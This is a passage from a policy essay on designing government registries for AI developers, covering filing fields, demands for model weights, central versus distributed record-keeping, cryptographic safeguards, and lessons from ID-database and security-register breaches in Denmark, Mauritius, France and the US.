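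BIS's own forms require more information. In January 2026, BIS began reviewing sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case, instead of presuming refusal. In exchange, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires exporters to supply many details about the chips, the buyer and the buyer's customers.

| Type of field | Model registry (McKernon and colleagues) | Customer checks (Egan and Heim) | January chip rule (BIS) |
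|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Developer's details; whether the model is open; what it does | Who the customer is | Remote users with ties to any of eight listed places, including China and Russia |
| Quantity | Number of parameters; compute; amount of data; hardware | Chip-hours, converted to operations | Units shipped in the US; speed, memory and power use of each chip |
| Safety evidence | Test methods and results; security standards; monitoring after release | Matches with a government "high-risk" profile | Buyer's customer checks; physical security; independent lab test |
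| Secrets | Architecture; type and source of training data | Little or nothing | Possibly the exporter's supply and order data |

Identity fields are the easiest to defend when the filer is a company. They become more sensitive when the customer is a person or when a form requires the names of a company's own customers, as the January rule does. To sell H200s, an exporter must get the buyer to identify any remote users who are in one of the eight places or belong to a group headquartered there. BIS expected its change to bring 100 more applications a year and add 28.3 hours of paperwork in all. That is 17 minutes per application, which is too little time to trace a buyer's customers and their parent companies.

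Quantity fields hold numbers that the company needs for its own purposes, and an outsider can often check them. The January rule, for example, requires an American laboratory with no financial stake in the sale to test a sample from each shipment to confirm that the chips perform as the exporter described. A registry could similarly check whether a developer's compute figure roughly matches its cloud provider's bill, without seeing the model.

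Safety evidence is more useful to officials but harder to ask for, because a question about danger can become a demand for an opinion. Egan and Heim partly avoid this difficulty by proposing that the government write the high-risk profiles and providers report matches, so providers would not have to form their own views. But a bad profile would produce thousands of bad reports, each about a customer who may never learn of the report.

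Some safety evidence is also secret. A description of how a developer protects its model weights reassures a regulator but would be just as useful to someone trying to steal them. A drafter could ask only whether the developer meets a named security standard and who checked, and leave the details of the protections with the developer. The McKernon proposal calls for a description of the standards, which could mean either the name of the standard or the details of the protections.

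Architecture and training data are the hardest fields to justify in a general registry. A broad description of a model's design might help a specialist forecast progress, but it is hard to name a decision an official would make differently because of it. Taiwanese judges found the same weakness in the fingerprint law, where the government could think of uses but had not shown that any of them required everyone's prints. The case for reporting the source of training data is stronger, because a regulator might act on it if the data included stolen medical records. Even then, the regulator could ask for the source when it had grounds, instead of requiring everyone to report it in advance.

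Fields that look harmless separately can also reveal a secret when combined. A chip report gives the size of a cluster, a cloud provider's file gives the start date, and a developer's entry gives the planned size of the model. A competitor with all three could estimate Larkfield's release date fairly well. Sykes's point about information the state already holds applies here, because the new intrusion comes from joining the records. Drafters should therefore check what a form's fields would reveal alongside the other records the same officials can see.

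### The demand for model weights

McKernon and colleagues propose asking how many parameters a model has, whereas S.5061 would give the National Security Agency access to all the parameters themselves (the weights). The weights are the finished product, and the other reported information describes them.

The bill's aim is legitimate, and requiring developers to hand over model weights is plainly a suitable way to pursue it. With the weights, government testers can strip out a model's safeguards, retrain it on dangerous material and find out what a determined thief could do with it. They can also check whether a developer has shown officials a tamer version than the one it releases.

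S.5061 would struggle to show necessity in a court that applied the full test. Evaluators working inside the companies, as in the SAFE AI Act's draft, could do much of the same testing without the model file leaving the building. To prove that the tested model is the released one, a developer could file a hash commitment, a short code computed from the weights that changes if anyone alters them. The government could reply that its most sensitive tests use classified material, which it can't take to a company's office. That is a serious argument for some tests on some models, but the bill would demand the file for every model it covers.

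The *Comdribus* judgment suggests a narrower version. The statute would state what the agency wants the weights for, and officials would first test the model on the company's premises. They would ask for the weights only if those tests left a specific concern that they could not resolve there, and they would give the company written reasons. Larkfield would probably never have to hand over its weights.

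The NSA would lose some time under this version, because a dispute about reasons could use up most of the 21 days that S.5061 guarantees it. Legislators could start that period earlier, when a developer's training run crosses a compute threshold, to give officials several weeks for the first round of tests. For models that never cross the threshold, which Kaplan says included most of Anthropic's in 2026, the period would have to start with the developer's own test results.

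## One central database or records held in several places

Once drafters have settled what Larkfield must report, they have to decide who keeps the records. One ministry could hold every filing in a single database, or developers and cloud providers could keep the records until an official had a reason to ask for them. Courts in Mauritius and France faced a similar choice with fingerprints. They let the state collect the prints, and the harder argument was about where to keep them afterwards.

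### Mauritius deletes its fingerprint file

Mauritius amended its identity card law in 2013 to introduce a card with a chip. Every adult citizen had to give fingerprints, which went onto the chip and into a central register. Maharajah Madhewoo, who had not applied for a card, sued.

The Supreme Court of Mauritius decided the case in May 2015. The constitution has no general right to privacy, so the judges relied on a clause against searches of the person and held that compulsory fingerprinting is such a search. They still found it justified because the government had identified a specific problem. Mahadew (2018) recounts in *Does the Mauritian Constitution protect the right to privacy?* that officials had found more than 700 cases of people applying for the new card more than once, which a search for duplicate prints would catch.

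The government lost on keeping the prints. L'Express' *What Pazhany Rangasamy's case against SIM card registration is about* (2024) quotes the judges' complaint about the "relatively low threshold" for access under the Data Protection Act. They cited a clause that opened a person's data to anyone who said they needed it for legal advice. No judge supervised access, and Madhewoo's expert had persuaded the court that hackers might get in. The government responded by deleting the central prints, which L'Express says belonged to 900,000 people. After that, it kept an applicant's prints only until it had issued the card.

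Madhewoo also wanted to stop the collection of fingerprints, so he appealed to the Privy Council in London, the final court for Mauritius. He lost in October 2016. In *Madhewoo v The State of Mauritius and another* (2016), Lord Hodge remarked that without prints on the register, officials might miss someone who applied twice under different names. The judges also reworded the lower court's order to say that a law for storing fingerprints was permissible "in principle". The government hadn't appealed on storage, so that question was not before them, but the rewording suggests that the central file might have survived with better safeguards. The government also told them that it had issued no chip readers, so its officials couldn't read the prints on the cards.

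Madhewoo then complained to the UN Human Rights Committee, which found in 2021 that storing the prints on the card also violated his right to privacy. Mauritius had said it needed the prints to prevent identity fraud. The committee replied that deleting the central copies "renders the objective of making comparisons with previously submitted biometric data ineffective" (quoted in LALIT's *I.D. Card Findings*, 2021). According to Power Law Africa's *Human Rights Committee finds Mauritian biometric identity scheme violates right to privacy* (2021), the state never explained how prints on individual cards would prevent fraud, and it gave too little information about how it protected them. Two members dissented. One thought Madhewoo was not yet a victim because nobody had taken his fingerprints. The other thought the majority had not really explained why on-card storage was arbitrary.

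LALIT, a left-wing party that had campaigned against the card, was uneasy about the win. It read the committee as implying that Mauritius would not have lost if it had kept the central file. That reading probably goes too far, since the committee also demanded detailed rules on access, storage and destruction, which the central file had lacked too. LALIT had a stronger point about the photographs, which stayed in the central database throughout because Madhewoo had not challenged them.

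A registry's records have to be stored where they can be used for the purpose that justified collecting them. Suppose Congress required compute reports to catch developers who split one training run among several cloud companies, then left each report with the company that wrote it and gave nobody a way to compare them. Larkfield could argue, as Madhewoo did, that the government was collecting data for a purpose it had made impossible to achieve.

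### France strikes down one central file and accepts another

In March 2012 the French parliament passed a law creating a central file for passports and identity cards, with two fingerprints and a photograph of each holder. Opposition members referred it to the Conseil constitutionnel, which can strike down a statute before it takes effect. In its *Décision n° 2012-652 DC du 22 mars 2012* (2012), the Conseil accepted that fighting document fraud was a proper aim, but held the file disproportionate on four grounds taken together:

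- the nature of the data, since police can match fingerprints with traces that people leave without knowing it;
- the scale, since the file would cover almost every French citizen;
- the technical features, since an official could search the file with a fingerprint as well as with a name;
- the conditions of access, since police could consult it for purposes unconnected with issuing documents.

Parliament had considered a central file without the third defect. An amendment published by the Assemblée nationale called for a design known as the weak link, which the Senate had supported. Suppose the state sorts the prints of 60 million people into 6,000 drawers of 10,000 prints each, and records only which drawer goes with which name. When someone applies for a new passport as Claire Martin, they give a fingerprint and the software looks for it in her drawer. If the applicant is an impostor whose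 own prints are on file, the chance that those prints are in her drawer is about 1 in 6,000, so the check catches nearly all such fraud. But an investigator who starts from a print found on a window gets 10,000 names instead of one.

In October 2016 the government tried again, by decree instead of statute. The decree merged the identity card records into TES, an existing passport file that already covered about 15 million people and would grow to nearly 60 million. This time the interior ministry said that the system could only authenticate, meaning that an official could check the fingerprints of a named person but could not search by fingerprint to find a name.

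The Conseil national du numérique (2016), which advised the government on digital policy, could not confirm that the file needed to be central. It noted that fingerprints are only one of several checks on an application, and that the promised savings came mostly from other changes. The think tank GenerationLibre, which challenged the decree in court, argued that there was little fraud to prevent. Its *Mémoire en réplique* (2018) lists 334 cases of identity card fraud in 2013, 315 in 2014 and 279 in 2015, or roughly one a year for every 200,000 people in the planned file. These are only the detected cases, so the true number is presumably higher.

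The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, rejected the challenges in October 2018, largely because of the limits on searching and accessing the central file. It had upheld the older passport file in 2011 on similar reasoning, provided that the file held only the two prints that were also on the passport's chip. According to a text published by the Assemblée nationale, the government believes the judges in the 2012 decision never objected to a central file in principle. The 2018 ruling seems to support that reading. The file rejected in 2012 and the one upheld in 2018 had much the same contents, and the clearest difference between them was the kind of search an official could run.

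That limit may have been weaker in practice than on paper. La Quadrature du Net's *Observations complémentaires* (2025), filed with the French data-protection authority on behalf of the group and 15,248 complainants, describes a police officer who had a possible name for a suspect. The officer asked the agency that runs TES for that person's passport fingerprints and received a copy. Another office supplied the photograph and a mobile phone bill. The software had worked as designed, since the search began with a name, but a limit on searches doesn't stop officials from passing on the results.

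Most of the Conseil constitutionnel's objections don't apply to a list of a few dozen AI developers. The list is small, and people don't leave compute figures on things they touch, as they do fingerprints. The objection to the technical features, which allowed searches for purposes other than verifying identity, still applies. A cloud provider checking whether Larkfield has registered needs only a yes or no about that company. If the same login let the provider list every developer with a large run planned for the spring, a provider that also trains its own models could see its competitors' plans.

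### The record stays with its owner

The European Union chose to store the fingerprints for its identity cards on the cards themselves. The issuing office must delete its own copy once the holder collects the card, and at the latest 90 days after issue, unless national law separately allows it to keep one. The EU's Court of Justice accepted this arrangement in 2024, although legislators had used the wrong treaty article. Avoiding a central file did not make it necessary to collect fingerprints, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2018) had pointed out that the Commission's own impact assessment did not seem to support making them compulsory.

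The card solves a problem that AI registries share, which is how a government can trust a record it no longer holds. When the office issues the card, its software computes a hash from each block of data on the chip. A hash is a short code, like the one a developer could file for its model weights. The office signs the list of hashes with a secret key and stores the signed list on the chip. Years later, a border guard's reader recomputes the hashes and checks the signature. If a forger has replaced the fingerprints on the chip, the hashes won't match.

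So the state can detect tampering without keeping anyone's prints. What it gives up is the search for duplicates, as Mauritius found.

### Five ways to hold a registry's records

Larkfield's filing might contain its name, a compute figure of 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a release date and some safety test results. A government could hold or check that filing in at least five ways, and most real systems would combine some of them.

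With a *central file*, Larkfield sends everything to one office. Officials can compare its entry with all the others, search for gaps and spot figures that don't fit. The technology is as mature as any in government. The drawback is that one intruder or dishonest employee can take all the records. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) supports using compute to regulate AI, but lists leaks of commercial and strategic information among the main risks of doing so.

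A registry can split each entry into separate files with separate keys. One agency knows that Larkfield is developer 4471, another holds developer 4471's technical filing, and neither can read the other's file. Austria has done something similar with its population since the 2000s. A one-way calculation turns each person's number into a different code for each branch of government, so the tax office can't use its code to search health records.

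Officials will sometimes need to join the files, and they can do this with a key that no single office holds. In a method that Adi Shamir published in 1979, the key is the point where a straight line crosses the vertical axis. Suppose the key is 7 and the line is *y* = 7 + 3*x*. Three offices each receive one point on the line: (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two offices can draw the line through their points and find the key. An office with only one point learns nothing about the key, because a line through that point could cross the axis anywhere. Real systems use the same method with enormous numbers and arithmetic that wraps around, and commercial key-management products have offered it for years.

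If two offices agree, the regulator can check everything it could with a central file. But separating the records hides the identities of AI developers much less well than those of Austrians. Only a few companies could do a run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations on 50,000 rented chips, and anyone who follows the industry could guess which of them was developer 4471.

With *records held by providers*, the cloud company keeps the file and produces it on request, as banks do. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue that providers could act as record keepers and verifiers, mostly using information they already have. They think basic technical data, such as how heavily the chips are working, would probably let a provider tell training from running a finished model, which a bill alone doesn't show. They concede that customers might learn to disguise their work. Without access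 to Larkfield's code and data, a provider can't currently confirm what data Larkfield trained on or whether it ran a particular safety test. A registry could therefore use billing records in 2026, but it couldn't yet rely on providers to check a customer who is trying to hide something.

Keeping records in several places can also be challenged, as happened in Mauritius. After the 2015 ruling, the government issued regulations that required phone companies to collect a photograph from every SIM card user and store it in their own databases, which the telecoms regulator could consult. Pazhany Rangasamy, an opposition politician, sued in 2024. According to L'Express, he argued that the state was getting round the ban by making companies hold a database that it could not hold itself. The argument would be strong against a cloud rule that let officials search providers' customer files whenever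 they liked, because those files would together amount to a central database. Requiring officials to name a customer and give a reason for each request would largely answer his objection.

A *hash commitment* works like the signed list on the identity card. Larkfield keeps its filing and sends the regulator only a hash of it, which is 64 characters long under the common SHA-256 standard. If an incident later leads to an investigation, Larkfield hands over the filing and an official recomputes the hash. If the two hashes match, Larkfield has not changed the filing since it sent the hash.

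A hash hides only what an outsider can't guess, so Larkfield adds a long random number to the file before hashing it. Without that number, a competitor who obtained the hash of a file containing only the planned release date could hash all 365 dates in the year and find the match in well under a second. With a 128-bit random number, the competitor would need about 3 × 10³⁸ guesses.

Larkfield can also reveal one field without the rest. It hashes eight fields separately, each with its own random number, then combines the hashes in pairs until one remains, which it files. To prove the compute figure later, it shows that field, its random number and three of the other hashes, and the official recomputes the final hash and checks it against the one filed. Web browsers already rely on public logs built this way to catch fraudulent website certificates, so the method is well tested.

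A hash can't show that the filing was true when Larkfield wrote it. It also can't restore a filing that Larkfield has deleted, so the statute would need a duty to keep the original and a penalty for losing it. Retraining a model or compressing it to cut running costs changes the hash of its weights. A developer that updates its model every week would have to file every week, and an official who found a mismatch would have to work out whether the cause was fraud or routine maintenance.

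*Computation in sealed hardware* lets the regulator get an answer from records that it never sees. The method, which the industry calls confidential computing, takes four steps:

1. The chip's manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip at the factory and vouches for it with a certificate that anyone can check.
2. Larkfield and the regulator agree on a small program that reads usage records and answers a single question, such as whether a run passed 10²⁶ operations.
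3. The chip loads the program, computes its hash and signs the hash with the secret key. Both sides can now confirm that a genuine chip is running the agreed program.
4. Larkfield sends in its records, encrypted so that only that chip can open them. The chip returns a signed yes or no.

Cloud companies already sell sealed hardware, mainly to customers who want to keep their data private from the cloud company. Using it to prove facts to a government is much less developed, and Heim and colleagues thought that proving detailed facts about a training run would need further research. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rated twenty mechanisms for overseeing models in use, with sealed hardware among the technologies involved. Fifteen had commercial technology in production, but none was adequate against a state that was running the models itself. The ratings are one researcher's, and a second rater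 checked only seven of them, but the pattern is plausible. In October 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract secret keys from current Intel and AMD processors using equipment costing less than $1,000. Sealed hardware is therefore better at keeping a curious cloud company from seeing Larkfield's data than at stopping a dishonest owner from deceiving a regulator.

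### Expected losses from a breach

A central database is dangerous because one breach exposes every record, but dividing the records among several holders does not necessarily reduce the number stolen. Suppose a registry has 100 files, held either by one office or by ten companies with ten files each. If a breach exposes every file the victim holds, breaches at all ten companies would expose as many files as one breach at the office.

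| Arrangement | Yearly risk for each holder | Expected files lost a year | Chance of at least one breach | Chance of losing all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One holder of 100 files | 2% | 2 | 2% | 2% |
| Ten holders of 10 files | 2% | 2 | 18% | About 1 in 10¹⁷ |
| Ten holders of 10 files | 5% | 5 | 40% | About 1 in 10¹³ |

The expected loss is the risk multiplied by the number of files, so dividing the files among holders with equal risk does not change it. The chance of at least one breach rises, because the probability that all ten holders stay safe for a year is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82 per cent. Over five years, the ten holders would have a 64 per cent chance of at least one breach, against 10 per cent for the single office. But dividing the files makes losing all of them very unlikely.

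Which result is better depends on how harm grows with the size of a breach. If exposing a hundred files is ten times as bad as exposing ten, the two arrangements tie at 2 per cent. But files on the whole industry are probably worth more together, because a foreign intelligence service could compare every developer's plans. If harm grew with the square of the number of files exposed, the central office's expected harm would be ten times as great. But if any breach would make developers stop cooperating, a series of small ones could be worse than a rare large one.

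The 5 per cent row shows the expected loss if small holders have weaker security, since a small cloud company may well be easier to break into than a ministry. The largest cloud companies may be harder to break into, because they employ far more security staff than a new government office could. If each of the ten holders had a 0.5 per cent risk of a breach each year, the expected loss would be half a file a year.

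The tiny figures in the last column assume that breaches are independent, which they probably aren't. If all ten holders bought the same record-keeping software, and each year there were a 1 per cent chance that a flaw in it exposed every holder's records, the chance of losing all 100 files would be at least 1 per cent, and the expected loss would rise to about three files. A regulator that orders ten companies to use one approved reporting tool could create this risk without noticing.

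The comparison also understates the risk of a central registry, for a reason specific to AI. Mauritius and the EU's card offices could delete their copies after issuing a card, but Larkfield and its cloud provider can't delete the compute records, because they need them to run the business and send the bills. A central registry therefore adds a second copy. If the registry and the ten companies each have a 2 per cent risk of theft a year, thieves will obtain about four files a year on average instead of two.

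### What a central office can do that ten companies can't

The best argument for a central office is that it can add up the computing a developer uses across providers. Suppose Larkfield wanted to avoid notice and rented the same 50,000 chips' worth of computing from five providers in turn, for fourteen days each, copying the half-trained model from one to the next. Each provider would see at most 6 × 10²⁵ operations and could truthfully report that the computing it supplied was below a reporting threshold of 10²⁶. Only someone who could see every provider's figures would find that the run used 3 × 10²⁶ operations in total.

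Even then, the central office would need reports from well below the threshold, perhaps from 10²⁵ operations upwards, because it can't search for duplicates without records to compare. It would therefore have to collect records on many more customers, the same trade-off that Mauritius got wrong.

Officials can get much of the benefit of a central database with less data. Since 2008, EU police forces have been able to search one another's DNA databases under rules known as the Prüm decisions. The search returns only whether there is a match, and an officer who gets one must then ask the other country for the person's name. A compute registry could copy this. Each provider would turn the name of the customer's ultimate parent company into a code, using a secret key that all the providers share, and would send the central office only the code and the number of operations. The office would add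 up the operations for each code and ask for a name only when a total passed 10²⁶.

A plain hash of the company's name would not be safe, because anyone could hash a list of known AI companies and look for matches. The random number that protects a hash commitment wouldn't work either, because each provider would produce a different code for the same customer. The shared key avoids both problems as long as the central office doesn't have it. Both this scheme and a central file of names would fail if Larkfield rented through companies with no visible connection to it.

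A central office is also faster. An official can search its records the same day, whereas ten providers would each consult a lawyer about the request and perhaps contest it, as *Patel* entitles American hotels to do. In an emergency, a week's delay at each provider might defeat the purpose of having records.

Holding records in several places also increases the number of people who must be trusted. In *Whalen*, 41 New York employees and investigators had access to the prescription files. If ten companies each gave that many people access to their records, the government would have to rely on 410 people, most of whom it had not hired or vetted. A few dozen developer filings would fit on one computer in a locked room with no outside connection, which no large ID system could manage. For a list that short, a central file is probably better, as long as it doesn't hold model weights. The case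 for leaving records with providers gets stronger as the register expands to cover thousands of customers.

### Developers that own their data centres

Keeping records with the provider works because the provider has little reason to lie for its customer. That safeguard disappears when a company such as Google or Meta trains models in its own data centres, because it then records its own usage. Heim and colleagues say that such companies should not escape the rules by calling their computing internal, and would treat them as providers to themselves. This would make the companies responsible for keeping records, but it would not give the regulator a reason to believe those records.

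Hash commitments would help somewhat. The owner could send the regulator a hash of its usage log every day, with each day's log including the previous day's hash. If the owner rewrote a week of March logs after an incident in June, every later hash would change and no longer match the ones the regulator already had. But the hashes would not stop the owner from writing a false log in March.

To catch a false log, officials need figures from someone other than the company. Chip makers know roughly how many chips the company bought, and a chip register would record that number, which officials could use to estimate the most computing the company could have done. The electricity supplier knows how much power the site used. A cluster like the one Larkfield rents, drawing nearly 100 megawatts for seventy days, would use almost 168,000 megawatt-hours, and an owner whose log showed idle chips would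 have to explain the bill. The site reports in Senator Warner's Data Center Act would give officials an electricity figure to compare with the log, though only an annual one for existing sites.

Like a cloud bill, neither figure shows whether the chips were training a model or running one, so the owner could disguise a training run as customer traffic. Sealed hardware is meant to settle the question by having the chips count and sign for training work, but the owner of a data centre always has the physical access needed for the attacks that defeated it in 2025. For these companies the regulator would probably have to send inspectors, who could compare the logs with the machines and question the engineers.

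## What leaked from ID and security databases

Thieves have got into government records through other people's accounts, flaws in software that agencies bought, and companies legally required to keep files. The largest leaks have come from population registers. AI registries are more like security databases, which hold fewer but more dangerous entries. The closest match is an American register of sites with hazardous chemicals. An intruder reached it in January 2024.

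### Borrowed access in Denmark

Denmark's Central Person Register (CPR) stores residents' names, addresses and the ten-digit numbers they use with banks, hospitals and government offices. Each number begins with the person's date of birth. The register holds about 11 million records for a country of 6 million because it also covers people who have died or moved abroad. It isn't biometric, but private companies with a legitimate interest can pay to look people up in it. An AI registry would work in much the same way if cloud providers had to check their customers against it.

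Over ten days in September 2026, someone used one small company's account to make well over 14 million lookups in Denmark's CPR database, more than 16 a second. About 8.8 million returned a record, according to *'A deeply serious incident': Denmark's CPR breach hits 8.8 million* (Constantin, 2026). Officials noticed on the evening of Friday 2 October, when they went to bill the company and saw the size of the invoice. They cut off its access, and the police went to its offices the next day. The government told the public on Monday.

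Det Centrale Personregister's *Omfattende uautoriseret adgang til borgeres CPR-oplysninger* (2026) confirmed that someone had misused a company's lawful access to the register. The IT firm Pays later confirmed that the access was its own. How the intruder obtained it is less certain. An anonymous hacker told the newspaper Politiken that a former employee's leaked password had been enough and that the job had not been especially difficult, according to B.T.'s *Den fynske it-virksomhed Pays er blevet udnyttet i CPR-sagen* (2026).

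The format of the numbers probably helped the intruder. Six digits give the date of birth, which leaves 10,000 possible numbers for each date and about 365 million in total. Only about 3 per cent of those can be in the register, but about 60 per cent of the intruder's attempts succeeded, so the intruder either knew how officials assign the last four digits or started from a list. A customer register with sequential numbers would have the same weakness, and long random numbers would avoid it.

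Denmark already prohibited this kind of searching. Under the ministry's terms, a company may look up only a specified group of people whom it has already identified individually. Fourteen million lookups by a small firm can't have met that condition, so the software evidently didn't enforce it. B.T.'s *Misbrug af CPR-adgang stod på i ti dage* (2026) reports that Christina Egelund, the digitalisation minister, admitted that the safeguards around the firm's access had not been good enough. The intruder did not get the names and addresses of people who had asked the register to protect them.

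An alarm for unusual numbers of searches would have caught the Danish intruder on the first day. It would protect a register of AI developers much less, because forty lookups might copy the whole list, and an official could easily make that many in a morning. But a supervisor can review every lookup in a register that short and ask the reason for it.

A separate breach of the Danish register exposed 11,000 people's data, and police detained an 18-year-old over it, according to Euronews' *Denmark arrests teenager over data breach affecting 11,000 people* (2026).

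Other population registers have leaked on a similar scale. *Data breach at Denmark’s national population register exposes 8.8 million people* (Martin, 2026) lists several cases. In 2018 the Tribune, an Indian newspaper, reported that a buyer could get access to a billion people's Aadhaar details in ten minutes for 500 rupees, though it is not known how many records anyone took. In 2021 a hacker reportedly stole the Argentine government's ID database for the entire population. Denmark had an earlier incident in 2015, when two unencrypted CDs with data on more than five million people went to the Chinese visa centre in Copenhagen by mistake. Officials found no evidence that anyone had copied them.

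Companies' records leak too. In August 2026, Latvia's road traffic agency confirmed that hackers had taken data from payment receipts going back to 2008 (Antoniuk, 2026, *Latvian officials resign after cyberattack exposes data on 1.2 million people*). The receipts concerned 1.2 million people and 200,000 businesses and other legal entities, and they included registration numbers, payment amounts and dates. The oldest receipts can't have been much use to the agency after eighteen years, but it still had them when the hackers broke in.

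### The register of dangerous chemical sites

From 2007 the US government ran the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards. A site that held a listed chemical above a set quantity and concentration had to report it, much as a developer would have to report a training run above a compute threshold. Officials then required covered sites to file more information. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends federal networks, kept the filings in its online Chemical Security Assessment Tool. Each type of record has a fairly close equivalent in proposals for AI registries.

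| Chemical filing | What it held | Closest AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Top-Screen survey | Site layout, which listed chemicals it held and how it stored them | Compute report or data-centre entry |
| Security vulnerability assessment | Critical assets and gaps in the site's protection | A developer's account of how thieves might take its weights |
| Site security plan | Existing and planned protections | Description of security standards |
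| Staff vetting file | Names and birth dates of workers and visitors, checked against a terrorist watchlist | Vetting of staff who can reach the weights |
| User account | Name, title, business address and telephone number | Compliance officer's details |

The intruder got in through Ivanti Connect Secure, a commercial product that lets staff connect to a network remotely. On 19 January 2024, CISA ordered other federal agencies to protect themselves against serious flaws in the product, and CISA's director later said the agency had quickly followed its own order. The intrusion still began on 23 January, according to the letter CISA (2024) sent to chemical companies that June. The intruder installed a web shell, a small program for running commands on a machine remotely, and used it several times over two days. A security researcher and a supplier alerted CISA, which took the system offline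 on 26 January.

Nobody has confirmed that any records left the system. CISA had encrypted everything in it and told the companies that it had found no evidence of theft. But in an April notice to Congress, which Grassley (2025) published, the Department of Homeland Security said that CISA "cannot disprove access or exfiltration with a high degree of confidence", because it had too little visibility into what had happened inside an "antiquated" system. Investigators had also found copies of the encryption keys in the same environment, although CISA said that the intruder could not have seen them. In the June letter, CISA told companies that the keys were hidden but didn't mention the copies, or that poor visibility had limited the investigation.

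An AI registry could easily end up in the same position. If its logs were too thin, an official would have to tell Larkfield that an intruder had been in the registry for two days and might have read its filings. Larkfield would have to assume the intruder had read them. Keeping detailed logs on a separate machine, where an intruder in the registry can't alter them, is a small expense compared with the harm from that uncertainty.

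The department told Congress that much of the information about chemical sites might already be public and that the vetting file generally was not. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, described the contents as some of the country's most sensitive industrial information. Each description fits part of the system. A plant's address and main products are often easy to find, but a plant manager wouldn't publish a list of security gaps. The department's statement about the sites seems too relaxed, because it covered security plans and vulnerability assessments as well as surveys.

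The department's formal assessment considered only the people in the vetting file and found a moderate risk of harm to them. The department published no comparable assessment for the plants. The file covered 506,191 people who had sought access to high-risk areas, usually as a condition of a job. Every entry had a full name and date of birth, but fewer than 1 per cent had details such as a passport number. A breach of an AI registry might expose thirty compliance officers and the security arrangements of the whole industry. If officials measured that breach by the number of people affected, they would rate it as trivial. The statute should therefore require an assessment of what the stolen information allows someone to do, whether or not it concerns a person.

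CISA took almost five months to write to the companies about the breach. It could not write to the vetted workers at all, because it had never collected their addresses and was not authorised to. Instead, it asked the companies to pass on the warning voluntarily and without payment. Courts usually favour collecting less data, as the ID rulings show, but in this case the workers needed CISA to have their addresses. An AI registry can avoid this problem by requiring the company that submits a person's details to forward any breach notice to them.

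The register should probably have been empty by the time of the intrusion. Congress had let the programme's legal authority lapse in July 2023, but officials still held sixteen years of filings that they could no longer require. If the law had ordered the filings deleted when it expired, the intruder would have found very little.

CISA had also assessed the system's security itself before authorising it to operate. The intruder reached a second CISA system through the same product. Senator Charles Grassley complained in March 2025, more than a year after the intrusion, that the agency still had not given Congress its forensic findings. A new AI office in the Commerce Department would have less security experience than CISA and be a more attractive target. An outside auditor should test the office's systems before any developer files with it.

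### Salt Typhoon and the wiretap systems

US law requires telephone companies to be able to tap a line when a court orders it, so they run systems that handle those orders. In 2024, investigators found that Chinese hackers known as Salt Typhoon had broken into several of these companies. The FBI and CISA jointly confirmed that hackers tied to the Chinese government had stolen customers' call records and reached the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics. The hackers had also copied some information that law enforcement had requested under court orders.

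The Wall Street Journal reported more specifically that the group might have gained and kept access to the systems the companies use to carry out court-ordered wiretaps. TechTarget repeats this alongside the joint statement, which doesn't go as far. A senior FBI official told reporters that the wiretap systems were only one of several targets, according to Nextgov's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024). The hackers were already inside the companies' networks, and the wiretap systems gave them more to copy, so it is an exaggeration to say that wiretap laws let them in.

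Removing the hackers took a long time. Officials had been investigating since late spring 2024, but according to The Record, they told reporters in December that the hackers probably still had access. Officials also published guidance to help engineers find and expel the group. In August 2025, CISA, the National Security Agency, the FBI and foreign partners issued a joint advisory (CISA, 2025) on activity by Chinese state hackers in networks worldwide that overlapped with Salt Typhoon's.

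A foreign intelligence service that obtains a list of wiretap orders learns which of its agents the FBI suspects. If officials leave compute records with cloud providers, their requests for those records would form a similar list of customers that had attracted attention. Suppose the Commerce Department asked three providers about Larkfield in one week. A spy who read only those requests would learn that officials suspected Larkfield of splitting a training run among them. If the spy worked for Larkfield, Larkfield could move the rest of the run to a provider abroad.

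Officials could hide which customer they are interested in by requesting twenty customers' files at once, but that would mean searching nineteen customers without a reason, which the judges in *Comdribus* told the police not to do. Encrypting the requests and limiting them to a few named employees at each provider is easier to defend in court.

### Contractors and foreign suppliers

Under a know-your-customer rule, many cloud providers would hire a specialist firm to check identities. One such firm, IDScan.net, scans identity documents for concert venues, cannabis shops and Hertz car rental. In September 2026 it confirmed that hackers had stolen driving licences, passports and other documents from its cloud systems. The hackers had been inside those systems for a year before anyone noticed, according to The News International's *153 million driver's licences stolen in IDScan breach* (2026).

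A graduate student who rents chips on a personal credit card would be exposed to such a breach even if they had never heard of the firm. A provider can reduce the risk by having the supplier return a yes or no and delete the scan, as card offices in the EU must delete fingerprints after issuing a card. Legislators would have to make clear that this is enough, because a rule requiring a copy of the document for five years would force the provider or its supplier to keep the data that thieves want.

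India's dispute over foreign suppliers has lasted much longer and has produced no ruling on the merits. In July 2010 the Aadhaar authority hired three suppliers to build its biometric system, according to Mainstream Weekly, whose contributor had acted for the man who later sued. The suppliers were Accenture, the American firm L-1 Identity Solutions, and a consortium led by the French company Morpho. Mathew Thomas, a retired colonel and defence scientist, asked the Karnataka High Court to void the contracts and stop the government from using the database for any purpose.

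According to MediaNama (2022), Thomas's lawyer said that the contracts gave foreign companies access to Aadhaar data without citizens' consent, and that this access threatened national security. These allegations concerned what the suppliers could do, and the case did not establish that any of them had leaked a record. In October 2022 the judges told Thomas to go to the Supreme Court, where he had already raised privacy concerns about Aadhaar, according to NDTV's *'Go To Supreme Court': High Court To Petitioner Against Aadhaar Contracts* (2022). His counsel withdrew the petition after some argument, and the Karnataka High Court (2022) left all his contentions open.

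*Plea Filed Before Karnataka High Court To Restore PIL Challenging Aadhaar Contracts* (James, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the court asked the government to respond to a plea to restore the petition. By then the contracts were sixteen years old. Even if Thomas eventually wins, a court can't undo what a supplier has already seen. Challengers to a registry contract would need to sue before the supplier starts work, which they can do only if the government publishes the contract in time.

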